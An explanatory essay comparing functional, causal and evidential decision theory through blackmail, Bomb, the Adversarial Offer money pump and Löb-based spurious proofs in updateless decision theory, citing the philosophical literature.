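Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which the threat doesn't depend on the blackmailer's honesty, because a program carries it out. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, only the agent can stop it, by wiring him $1,000 within 24 hours. He is a perfect predictor and does not want to incriminate himself, so he runs the program if and only if he predicts that she would pay. The program notifies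 her automatically, and everything in the notice is true.

A CDT agent who receives the notice treats it as fixed that the program is running. Paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her $1,000,000, so she pays. An EDT agent conditions on the notice, calculates the same two costs, and also pays. The blackmailer can foresee that both agents will pay, so both are safe targets.

An FDT agent compares two possible outputs of her decision procedure. If the procedure returns "pay" when the notice arrives, the blackmailer runs the program and she loses $1,000. If it returns "refuse", he never runs it and she loses nothing. She therefore refuses, and if the predictor is perfect, she never receives the notice.

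CDT and EDT agents can also see the advantage of refusing. Before the blackmailer has made his forecast, either would pay up to $1,000 for a device that bound her to refuse, which an FDT agent doesn't need. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an FDT agent who somehow held the notice would not want to rewrite herself to follow CDT for the occasion, because she would expect an agent who made such exceptions to receive more threats.

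### Blackmailers who make mistakes

The dispute about refusing only becomes practical when the blackmailer can be wrong, since otherwise no refuser ever hears from him. Let δ be the rate at which he mistakes refusers for payers, and suppose that he mistakes payers for refusers at the same rate. A payer then receives the notice with probability 1 − δ and loses $1,000. A refuser receives it with probability δ and loses $1,000,000. Refusing is the better policy when

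δ × $1,000,000 < (1 − δ) × $1,000

This holds when δ is below 1/1,001, or just under 0.1 percent. The condition and most of the figures below are a calculation made for this case, not one from the paper:

| Error rate δ | Average loss of a payer | Average loss of a refuser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.01% | $999.90 | $100 |
| 0.09% | $999.10 | $900 |
| 0.11% | $998.90 | $1,100 |
| 1% | $990 | $10,000 |

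Yudkowsky and Soares analyze an error rate of 0.09 percent, assuming for simplicity that payers always receive the notice. They conclude that an FDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving it, but add that the agent would pay if the error rate were 0.011 percent. This looks like a slip for 0.11 percent, since 0.011 percent of $1,000,000 is only $110.

An FDT agent will therefore pay some blackmailers. She pays one who is right 99 percent of the time, because he would mistakenly send notices to too many people who refuse to pay.

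The blackmailer has to worry about his mistakes as well. If a share s of the people he assesses are payers, he makes a profit only if

s(1 − δ) × $1,000 > (1 − s)δ × $1,000,000

When half of the people would pay, the accuracy the blackmailer needs to profit is the same as the accuracy that makes refusing the better policy. If only one person in a hundred would pay, he profits only if he makes no more than about one mistake in 100,000 forecasts, so people who refuse also protect each other.

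### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz describes a case in which he thinks refusing to pay is plainly irrational. You have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can prevent this by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent might really find herself in this position. You are also certain never to be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot build a reputation. An FDT agent refuses because people who would refuse seldom receive such threats. Schwarz asks how that could be relevant to someone who has already received one, since "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

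Because the blackmailer demands only $1, he must be a very accurate predictor for an FDT agent to refuse. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, she refuses only if he mistakes fewer than about one refuser in a million for a payer. If he mistakes one in 10,000, refusing would cost her $100 on average, so she pays the dollar. FDT therefore gives the advice Schwarz finds insane only about blackmailers far more accurate than any human judge of character. This does not answer his objection, since he can make the blackmailer in his example as reliable as he likes.

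Schwarz concedes that he cannot prove his verdict from premises that both sides accept, but he questions the claim that FDT agents do better. Among people who have received the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. FDT agents do better only if the comparison also counts the threats they never receive. He agrees that this comparison is sensible for an engineer who wants to build an agent that does well over its lifetime, but points out that the engineer's choice of agent would depend on the environment. For instance, somebody might reserve the worst choices for FDT agents.

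He also thinks the engineer could build a CDT agent with a vengeful streak. If she would rather ruin both herself and the blackmailer than submit, refusing is the act she prefers, so under CDT she refuses. In mechanical blackmail, she would have to value the pride of refusing at more than $999,000. Such an agent deters blackmailers as well as an FDT agent does, but because her pride doesn't depend on whether anyone has predicted her, she would also refuse a blackmailer who threatens people at random. Refusing deters nobody in that case, and an FDT agent would pay.

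### Bomb

The philosopher Will MacAskill makes a similar objection with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor left a note saying that the prediction was "right" and that the bomb is therefore in the left box. The predictor's error rate was one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe and knows that nobody will ever predict her again.

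CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box, because if her procedure returned "left", the simulation would almost certainly have done the same, and there would be no bomb. On average, the policy of taking the left box costs her one trillion-trillionth of the value of her life. This is less than $100 unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion.

An FDT agent can see the bomb and knows what it will do, but still takes it. MacAskill argues that this violates a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her the most utility. She needs no theory of expected utility to see this, and MacAskill considers it a minimal constraint on any theory of choice.

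A commenter on the essay pointed out that the case does not specify what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left box, she takes it, and so would the real agent if she saw no bomb. The real agent then sees a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, and in that case even an agent who chooses whole policies takes the right box. FDT gives the disturbing advice only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb.

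### Why an informative note needs a counterfactual predictor

The proposal for pragmatic FDT, the variant that looks for processes matching the agent's own, builds on this point by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do and does not visibly change her situation in response. Newcomb's predictor is straight because the agent cannot see whether box B is full. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, such as seeing a full box or receiving a demand.

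A straight predictor could not have left an informative note in Bomb. The agent reads the note before she chooses, so it is part of the situation he has to simulate, and he must settle its wording before he runs the simulation. But he decides whether to plant the bomb only after he sees the result, so a note written beforehand cannot tell her whether the bomb is there. To leave an informative note, he has to simulate her reading a note he may then throw away. For instance, he might leave both the note and the bomb if the simulated reader takes the right box, and neither if she takes the left.

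Like the mechanical blackmailer, the predictor in the XOR letter case is counterfactual. Both predict how the agent would respond to a message they may never send. If the agent would pay, the blackmailer sends his notice and she pays, so his prediction describes what actually happens. His prediction about an agent who would refuse concerns a situation that never occurs, because her refusal would lead him not to send the notice.

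Once a predictor works in this way, Bomb looks much like a ransomware attack:

| Bomb | Ransomware |
|---|---|
| The predictor puts a bomb in the left box and leaves a note | The extortionist encrypts a company's data and sends a demand |
| The agent takes the right box for $100 | The company pays $100 and recovers its data |
| The agent takes the left box with the bomb in it | The company refuses and bears a large loss |
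| The predictor expects "left" and plants no bomb | The extortionist expects a refusal and does not attack |

The only thing the comparison adds to Bomb is a motive for the predictor. If the company refuses, the extortionist has wasted an attack and risks trouble with the police, so he prefers to leave refusers alone. The wasted attack and the risk correspond to e in an honest threat. A company that refuses to pay will very occasionally lose its data because the extortionist misjudged it, and accepts this to avoid all the other attacks. The same thing happens in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Someone who rejects a low offer loses money, but proposers who expect rejection make better offers.

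The ransom comparison makes the FDT agent's choice easier to understand, but it also adds considerations missing from Bomb. Many people would refuse to pay a ransom to avoid rewarding extortion. In Bomb, nobody receives the $100, the predictor is dead, and there are no future extortionists to discourage. An FDT agent makes the same calculation in both cases, so a reader who would refuse the ransom but take the right-hand box is probably responding to something the calculation leaves out.

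### Judging the act or the policy

Abram Demski defends the FDT agent's choice in comments on MacAskill's essay. He argues that a policy should be judged by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns which branch she is in. As Bomb is described, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent who takes the left box does better than one who pays $100. Demski compares the objection to the complaint of a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* makes the same point by noting that someone who would take the left box keeps both her life and her money in all but one of a trillion trillion cases.

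The comparison with gambling omits the critics' main concern, which is that the agent in front of the bomb can still pay $100 and live. A gambler who has already placed a bet has nothing left to decide. A defender has to explain why the agent should treat her choice as already made, and cannot do that by citing the odds alone.

Demski argues that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite procedure for putting agents into it, and that the agent should then do well across the whole procedure. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it also covers the branches in which there is no bomb. If the problem consisted only of a box containing a bomb and another costing $100, an FDT agent would pay the $100. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, the agent should treat the two problems alike, because she knows the same things for certain in both.

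MacAskill replies that judging by prior probabilities gives absurd results elsewhere. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but have since tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. You should choose hummus, even though your earlier beliefs favour avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what the agent has learned. Even by your earlier beliefs, "choose whichever I turn out to like" does better than "always choose avocado", and that policy now tells you to choose hummus. This answer seems right because, unlike in Bomb, what you observe doesn't depend on a prediction of your choice.

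In game theory, this is the difference between a strategy that is best for the game as a whole and one that is also best from every later point. When a player has no opponent, one strategy can ordinarily meet both requirements. Demski says that CDT includes the second requirement and FDT does not.

MacAskill thinks the two sides are answering different questions. A standard for judging acts need not be a good procedure for making decisions, just as knowing that checkmate wins doesn't help a chess player choose an opening move. He suggests using CDT to evaluate acts, characters and rules separately. It may then be best to be the sort of person who refuses blackmail, but also best to pay once a threat has arrived. In that case, a person who refused would be acting irrationally because of a disposition that is rational to have.

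This account describes the advantages of refusing without endorsing refusal. Demski objects that separating the questions does not solve the problem. If CDT agents could choose how to make their future decisions, they would often choose a procedure more like FDT, whereas FDT agents would keep their own. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise doubt that a theory can be the right account of rationality if it advises its followers to stop using it. They report that some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this consequence and hold that rational agents can be inconsistent over time.

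Philosophers have long discussed the same conflict under the name of resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan against one's present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines whether a rational agent can do this, and discusses arguments that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to an act one does not prefer. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes a compromise that attributes verdicts like FDT's to a separate consideration, something like cooperating with one's past self, rather than to the theory of rational choice. A reader made a similar suggestion to Schmied, comparing the problem to the conflict between act and rule utilitarianism. Schmied disagreed, saying that FDT's supporters are right about the act itself but have not properly explained why.

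The compromise has trouble with an agent who never committed to anything. One participant in the discussion of Bomb argued that even a selfish person would want to commit to taking the left box before opening her eyes. Another replied that she had not done so, so it might be rational for her to take the right box now.

### Who commits first

The FDT agent's success against mechanical blackmail depends on how the blackmailer behaves. He makes his forecast, and then he leaves refusers alone. *The Blackmail Equation* asks what happens if the blackmailer settles his own conduct first. The baron considers four tactics, and for each of them he works out what the countess would do if she took it as given:

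| If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Baron's payoff | Countess's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He tells | He stays silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| He tells | He tells | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| He stays silent | He stays silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| He stays silent | He tells | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last tactic and collects his 10 units. This works only if he can respond to what she does, commit to that response in advance, and convince her that he has committed. She must also treat his tactic as a fact she can't influence. The post credits Yudkowsky with the term "superior epistemic vantage" for the baron's position. Two players can't both hold this position over each other, because each would have to treat the other's choice as fixed while expecting the other to respond to their own.

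Commenters on the post asked why the countess should not commit first to ignoring blackmail. One answered that whoever commits first wins. Her vow will stop the baron if he hears it before he threatens her, but it won't help her if she makes it after hearing a credible threat. The lying penalty gives a simple example. Suppose the countess has publicly said that she will never pay, and she would lose more than 90 units by breaking her word. Paying would then be worse for her than exposure, so a baron who knows this keeps quiet. If they both commit before hearing from each other, he has to expose the affair and each of them loses 100.

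Another commenter objected that no one commits "first", because what an agent would do in every situation is already a fact about her source code or character, and a vow only informs others of it. This is a natural view of programs that can read each other's code, but it leaves the problem of how the programs respond to each other. In the post's model, the countess loses because the baron's program tests tactics against hers, while hers takes his tactic as given. The author warns that the two programs might run forever against other opponents.

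The same difficulty limits the advice to refuse mechanical blackmail. Suppose some blackmailers run the program against everyone, whatever they predict, and the others predict perfectly. An agent who pays always loses $1,000, while one who refuses loses $1,000,000 whenever she meets an unconditional blackmailer. If more than one in a thousand blackmailers are unconditional and she cannot tell which ones, an FDT agent who takes their number as given does better by paying.

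The number of unconditional blackmailers may depend on the countess's policy, however. If she pays them, an ordinary blackmailer gains by becoming one. One of the commenters therefore suggested that she give in only to people who would have threatened her in any case, and never to anyone who became unconditional to exploit her. This would remove the incentive, but she would have to know which blackmailers had changed themselves for the money, and they would have good reason to hide it.

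## Bets that a causal agent accepts and loses

A CDT agent pays a threatener in order to prevent the harm. He will also lose money to a predictor who threatens nothing, says nothing false and lets him walk away for free. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, call their version of this the Adversarial Offer. A seller offers a buyer two closed boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. He may buy one box or neither, but not both. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy:

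| Seller's prediction | Box B1 | Box B2 |
|---|---|---|
| He buys B1 | Empty | $3 |
| He buys B2 | $3 | Empty |
| He buys neither | $3 | $3 |

The buyer and the seller both believe that her prediction has a 75 percent chance of being right. The buyer wants as much money as possible on average, and she can foresee the result of any coin or other randomizing device he has. She can truthfully tell him all of this, but she must keep the prediction secret, because a buyer who knew it would pick a full box.

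If he buys a box, there is a 75 percent chance that she foresaw it and left that box empty. The box he buys for $1 therefore holds an average of 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses $0.25 on average. An EDT agent makes this calculation and doesn't buy a box.

A CDT agent asks instead how likely each box is to be full, without taking his own purchase as evidence. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted B1, B2 or no purchase. Then

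P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

Since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is one half or more, whatever he believes about the prediction. He therefore expects to gain at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from at least one box, and he buys it. The seller always leaves $3 in at least one box, so the average box holds at least $1.50 and costs $1. The buyer's mistake, if it is one, is to value the box he picks without treating his choice as evidence that it is empty.

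### Why knowing the accuracy does not help

The buyer knows how accurate the seller is, but he uses this knowledge only to choose between the boxes. If he has almost decided on B1, he thinks there is a 75 percent chance that the seller predicted this, so B1 looks like a bad purchase. But B2 then has at least a 75 percent chance of being full, so it looks worth at least $1.25 more than its price. If he moves towards B2, the same reasoning makes B1 look better. He never finds a reason in the seller's accuracy to keep his dollar and leave.

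As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. After 1,000 such offers, each with a new prediction, he would have lost about $250 and would still expect to gain from the next box. If her predictions were perfect, he would lose his dollar every time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that CDT agents imagine a perfect predictor could be wrong, and in this case imagining that would lose him money.

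The same habit of holding the prediction fixed protects a CDT agent from the XOR letter, where the forecast determines only whether the letter is sent, not whether there are termites. But the seller's forecast determines what is in the boxes. B1 is empty far more often for people who buy it than for people who don't, so an agent who ignores that correlation ends up with worse boxes than average.

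According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, the theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem all recommend declining the offer. For FDT, this may depend on how the seller makes her predictions. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a predictor who sorts people into categories and predicts each person's choice from how others in the same category have chosen. Such a predictor has no model of the agent's decision procedure, and Neal suggests that FDT may then recommend taking both boxes. By the same reasoning, an FDT agent might buy from a seller who relied on statistics, and lose as a CDT agent does. The seller might well rely on statistics, since her accuracy is only 75 percent.

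### A loss that is certain

The $0.25 is only an average, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier choice that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's offer for $0.20. She has not tried to predict whether the buyer will accept, and he cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

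On Monday he knows that he will buy a box if she offers them. He treats that purchase like any other future event and estimates its result by ordinary conditional probability, which gives −$0.25. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the offer. This guarantees that he loses money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. An EDT agent who knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay, so the problem is Tuesday's choice.

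A simpler plan would be to sell him a box and then charge a small fee to take it back, since he regrets the purchase at once. But a buyer who foresaw returning the box might not buy it.

Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, discusses a similar pair of cases. In the Frustrater, devised by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells, an agent may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that together hold $100. If a reliable predictor expected her to take one box, he put all $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. At least one box always looks worth $50 or more, so a CDT agent takes a box instead of the envelope. Spencer then added an earlier choice between two rooms, one with $35 and one with the Frustrater. The CDT agent foresees that she would pick a box that is probably empty, so she takes the $35, although she could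 have had a sure $40 in the other room.

In *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, Ahmed (2018) concludes that CDT is wrong because it leads to guaranteed losses of this kind. He blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on their own acts, from which connections that any observer can see are irrelevant or invisible.

The method's scope is less clear. In the forum post *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski proposed selling the agent one bet as part of the act and another immediately afterwards, when her expectations have changed. A commenter objected that the first bet can change which act is best, and therefore what she later infers from her act. He thought the method worked in Death in Damascus, where a traveller must choose a city and Death has predicted the choice, but not in every case where CDT and EDT disagree.

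### Can the buyer make himself unpredictable?

One defence of CDT denies that the seller can predict the buyer. If she could not predict his choice, the box he picked would be full at least half the time, and he would gain at least $0.50 on average.

The seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance, however. If she is right with probability ½ + ε about which box the buyer will choose, she makes a profit on average by putting in any sum between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). At 51 percent accuracy, she could put in $2.02 and earn about a cent per sale. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people and, after about 2.2 million rounds, had won 61 percent more rounds than it had lost. If the buyer is a deterministic program and the seller has its code, she can predict its choice perfectly.

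Being able to toss a coin does not reliably protect a CDT agent from the seller. He never strictly prefers tossing it, because he expects a toss to earn no more than buying the box that looks best. If both look equally good, he may toss the coin, but he may also choose alphabetically, which the seller can predict. She can also discourage tossing by watching him and emptying both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing would then lose him about $1, so he chooses a box without it. The trap is less reliable if she only predicts whether he will toss a coin and leaves the boxes empty when she expects him to, because he may suspect that both are empty and buy neither.

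Neal argues that forbidding randomizing makes no sense, because CDT produces it in unstable problems. He imagines an agent with a button that switches her provisional choice and a timer that makes it final at a moment she cannot judge exactly. She presses the button whenever the other option looks better, but pressing it makes her more confident that she will choose that option, which makes the first look better again. Her final choice depends on when the timer runs out and on stray thoughts about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. Neal makes this argument about a different problem, Newcomb insurance, and leaves open whether it extends to the Adversarial Offer.

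If it does, the buyer alternates between B1 and B2 and ends up choosing each about half the time. The seller's claim to be 75 percent accurate would then be false for this buyer, so a truthful adversary could not make it. But the argument would have to rule out even 51 percent accuracy, and stray thoughts may not be enough to do that. The argument would also imply that a deterministic program with published code cannot follow CDT, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory.

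### Changing how the causal agent deliberates

The calculation for the Adversarial Offer uses the buyer's probabilities from before he deliberates. Schwarz rejects this in *More troublesome sequential choices*. On his version of CDT, an act must be best according to the agent's beliefs at the moment of choosing. None of the buyer's three options meets this condition. If he is about to take one box, he would rather have the other, and if he is about to decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full. On this version of CDT, he should therefore remain undecided. If the seller cannot predict how his indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday.

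If she can foresee it, there is no stable state. Schwarz is not drawn to the idea that buying is then right. He thinks declining is intuitively better, though he could understand someone who said that rationality gives no guidance here. He therefore rejects the charge that CDT tells the agent to buy, but he does not show that it clearly tells her to decline.

Solomon describes deliberation as a loop in which the agent works out which option has the highest expected utility, becomes more confident that she will choose it, revises her beliefs about the prediction, and repeats this until nothing changes. In the Frustrater, her confidence that she will take the envelope falls to zero through this process alone. The same would happen to her confidence that she will decline the Adversarial Offer, because buying one of the boxes always looks better than buying nothing.

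Solomon's own remedy is to drop the assumption that the agent is risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent starts from an option's worst outcome and gives less than full weight to the chance of something better. If she weights a chance p as p², and the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, she ends her deliberation about 85 percent sure that she will take the envelope.

The remedy is much weaker against the Adversarial Offer, which Solomon does not discuss. A buyer who thinks a box has probability s of being full would value buying it at −1 + 3s² dollars. At even odds this is −$0.25, so he would rather decline. But the more he leans towards declining, the more he suspects that the seller predicted this and filled both boxes. If her mistakes are spread evenly over the other two options, he ends his deliberation with only about a 5 percent chance of declining. To decline for certain, he would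 have to be so averse to risk that he replaced each probability p with something like p⁹.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a more effective change, dropping the premise that the buyer has a single set of probabilities. He might consider several sets, including one in which B1 is probably empty and one in which B2 is, and judge each purchase by the set that makes it look worst. Each box then looks like a bad purchase, so he buys neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that pays $1,000 more under any set of probabilities.

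They also consider a CDT agent who follows whatever policy he would have bound himself to before his first decision. He refuses to pay on Monday, because refusing both offers is better than paying. But following such a policy does not help him if the boxes are the only decision he faces. It can also make his choice in Newcomb's problem depend on a trivial earlier decision. For example, if he had to decide on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, and the predictor examined him on Friday, he would take one box on Saturday, but he might take both if he had not faced the peppermint decision.

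### Does a predictable loss show irrationality?

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) discusses how exploitation has traditionally been used as evidence of irrationality. In these arguments, an agent with circular preferences pays to return to where she started. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that similar arguments support expected utility, and find it odd to accept them for that purpose but not beyond it.

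A causal theorist can reply that an agent's judgements may reasonably change over time. In Newcomb's problem, for example, a CDT agent's judgements change once the predictor has examined her, because she can no longer influence what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that explanation for Newcomb's problem. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, since the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

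Dmitri Gallow defends CDT in a harder case, which Schwarz reports. An agent takes one of three boxes arranged in a circle and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next. A reliable predictor has foreseen both choices. She put nothing in the box he will end up with, $100 in the one after it and a debt of $100 in the one before it. The next box looks $100 better whether he expects to keep his box or swap it, so a CDT agent swaps. He ends up with an empty box and loses $60, while an agent who kept his first box, as the predictor foresaw, would have broken even.

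Gallow compares the agent at different times to separate people whose individually rational choices leave them all worse off, and calls the result an "intrapersonal tragedy of the commons". Schwarz objects that such tragedies cannot arise among people who all want to maximise the same total, as the agent does at both stages. He says instead that the setup favours EDT agents, because the predictor leaves a debt in the first box of anyone she expects to swap. That defence is harder to use for the Adversarial Offer, where every buyer could have kept his dollar by declining.

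Ahmed's Newcomb insurance shows that EDT agents can also choose plans that they could have improved on whatever the prediction was. As Neal presents it, the agent first takes one box or two. One box holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take it alone or, in the table's terms, predicted "one box"; otherwise it is empty, and the second box is always empty. She then bets on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and the opposite bet wins $75 or loses $25. With a predictor who is right 80 percent of the time, two of her plans compare as follows, where the averages are a calculation from Neal's payoffs:

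| Plan | Predicted "one box" | Predicted "two boxes" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that the prediction was right | $125 | −$75 | $85 |
| Take two boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 | $15 |

An EDT agent follows the first plan, although the second pays $50 more under either prediction. Ahmed uses the case to argue that "you could have done better" is not a special objection to EDT, since it applies to CDT agents too. But people who follow the first plan leave with $70 more on average, so an EDT agent has a reason to prefer it. A CDT agent who pays the $0.20 on Monday has no similar reason for his choice, because refusing both offers would have left him better off whatever the seller had predicted.

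## Valid proofs that mislead the agent that acts on them

An agent cannot refuse to deal with its own reasoning as easily as the buyer in the Adversarial Offer could refuse to deal with the seller, who is a stranger. Suppose an agent uses a component to search for proofs, and the agent checks each proof before acting on it. The component cannot get a false theorem past the check, but it can choose which valid proof to present, and some proofs exist only because the agent would act on them.

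A spurious proof is a valid proof that an act is best, where the conclusion holds only because the agent acts on the proof. Fallenstein first pointed out that such proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT. Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it (2012), turned the idea into an exact example in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*.

### The agent, the world and the searcher

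The world pays $5 if the agent takes action 1 and $10 if it takes any other action, such as action 2. The agent receives a proof from the searcher, and if the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. In outline:

```
World():
    if Agent(Searcher()) = 1, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

Agent(P):
    if P is a valid proof, for some action a and amount u, that
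        "Agent(Searcher()) = a implies World() = u, and
         Agent(Searcher()) ≠ a implies World() ≤ u"
    then return a
    otherwise, choose in some other way

Searcher():
    go through all possible proofs in order
    return the first one that proves X

X = "Agent(Searcher()) = 1 implies World() = 5, and
     Agent(Searcher()) ≠ 1 implies World() ≤ 5"
```

The searcher's code refers to X, and X refers to the searcher. Logicians and programmers have a standard technique for writing such self-referential text.

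cousin_it's first version had no searcher and simply handed the agent a proof P. It fails because P would have to describe what the agent does on reading P, so it would have to contain a complete copy of itself as well as the rest of the argument. A short program that finds the proof avoids this, because the proof only has to mention the program.

### Löb's theorem

The proofs in these examples usually belong to Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. PA can express statements about computer programs and about its own proofs. It can therefore express, for any statement S, the claim "if PA proves S, then S is true". Since mathematicians trust PA, one might expect it to prove this claim for every S. Löb's theorem says that PA proves it only for those S that it can prove anyway. Writing □S for "PA proves S":

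If PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

To prove S, it is therefore enough to prove that a proof of S would make S true. This is seldom useful, because the existence of a proof does not normally make anything happen. In cousin_it's example it does, because the agent acts on proofs:

1. Suppose X has a proof.
2. The searcher goes through every possible proof, so it eventually reaches a proof of X and returns it.
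3. The agent checks this proof, finds that it is valid and that it recommends action 1, and takes action 1.
4. The world pays $5.
5. The first half of X is therefore true. The second half is also true, because it only concerns the case where the agent does not take action 1. So X is true.
6. These steps show that if X has a proof, then X is true. They use nothing except the code of the three programs, so PA can carry them out.
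7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
8. The searcher finds the proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets $5 instead of $10.

### Why the proof contains no falsehood

The statement PA proved is true, even though the agent could have had $10. In logic, "A implies B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The agent takes action 1, so "if the agent does otherwise, it gets at most $5" is true, and so is "if the agent does otherwise, it gets a million dollars". The agent mistakenly reads the first of these sentences as a description of what it would get by acting differently. FDT needs hypotheticals that do describe this, and *Cheating Death in Damascus* lists them among the theory's unsolved problems.

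PA also proves, directly from the world's code, that action 2 pays $10 and that any other action pays at most $10. An agent that received this proof would take action 2, but the searcher ignores it because it is looking only for X. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov calls this "motivated skepticism" and says it is the only difference between this searcher and a normal one, which would accept any proof that an action is best.

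The requirement of validity still limits what the searcher can do. Suppose we build it to look for a different statement:

| What the searcher tries to prove | What would happen if the agent acted on it | Can PA prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 pays $5, anything else at most $5 | It takes action 1 and gets $5, so the statement is true | Yes |
| Action 1 pays $10, anything else at most $10 | It takes action 1 and gets $5, so the statement is false | No, if PA is consistent |
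| Action 2 pays $10, anything else at most $10 | It takes action 2 and gets $10, so the statement is true | Yes |

The searcher cannot exaggerate the payoff of the action it recommends, because the agent would take that action and falsify the claim. But it can understate the payoffs of the other actions by any amount, because the agent will not take them. The recommended action can therefore be very bad, and Nesov remarks that a searcher of this kind "can argue you into doing anything at all". If action 3 cost the agent a million dollars, the same eight steps would still produce a valid proof that action 3 is best.

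The searcher's report is true because the agent trusts it. If the agent took action 2 regardless of what it read, X would be false and no proof of it would exist. Similarly, an honest blackmailer gains nothing by threatening someone who would refuse, and some forecasts come true only because people believe them.

The forum post *pitfalls with proofs* discusses an agent that is even easier to mislead, because it obeys any proof that it will take a certain action, whether or not the proof mentions payoffs. The statement to prove is "when shown this proof, the agent takes action 1", which is true because the agent obeys such proofs. It is hard to see why anyone would build this agent, so cousin_it's agent is a more serious warning. It acts only on proof that an action is best, which sounds like a sensible rule.

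### The same failure by accident

A proof searcher can mislead the agent even if nobody designed it to. In cousin_it's modified example, the world runs a long, complicated computation before it pays the $10. A natural proof that action 2 is best has to work through that computation, so it becomes much longer. The spurious proof for action 1 stays about as short as before because it doesn't depend on the computation's result.

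A searcher might save time by starting with the actions that are likely to have short proofs. If it looks for a proof in favour of action 1 before it considers action 2, it does what the malicious searcher does, and the argument from Löb's theorem applies to it too. If the long computation ended in a payment of $0 instead of $10, the same searcher would lead the agent to the right action with a spurious proof, so a programmer who tested only that case would not notice the problem.

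The malicious searcher is very slow because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. cousin_it had tried to write a version that constructs the proof directly, but failed. A commenter, gRR, sketched a possible construction but did not work it out.

### Rigged worlds and planted proofs

Another commenter asked whether a world could mislead an agent that does its own searching. The agent checks proofs from shortest to longest and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. gRR tried several designs for such a world. In the last, the world searches for a proof that the agent takes action 1, using PA plus the assumption that PA is consistent. If it finds one, it pays $5 for action 1. Otherwise, it pays $10 for action 2. In either case, it pays nothing for any other action. A proof that the agent takes action 1 would make action 1 the best choice, and gRR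 hoped to use Löb's theorem to show that such a proof exists.

cousin_it found a gap in the argument. gRR had assumed that if action 1 is strictly best, then no statement that recommends another action can be true. But suppose the agent takes action 2 and gets nothing. Then "action 2 pays $0, and anything else at most $0" is true. So is "action 1 pays $1, and anything else less than $1", because the agent does not take action 1. gRR did not reply, so the discussion leaves open whether this world would mislead the agent.

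Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* describes a rigged world for which the argument does work. An agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and suppose the agent crosses anyway. Its code makes it cross only if PA also proves that crossing leads to 10 or to 0. PA would then have proved incompatible things about an act that the agent really performs, so PA would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. Hence, if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent stays put. Yet if PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, the troll would not have blown up the bridge.

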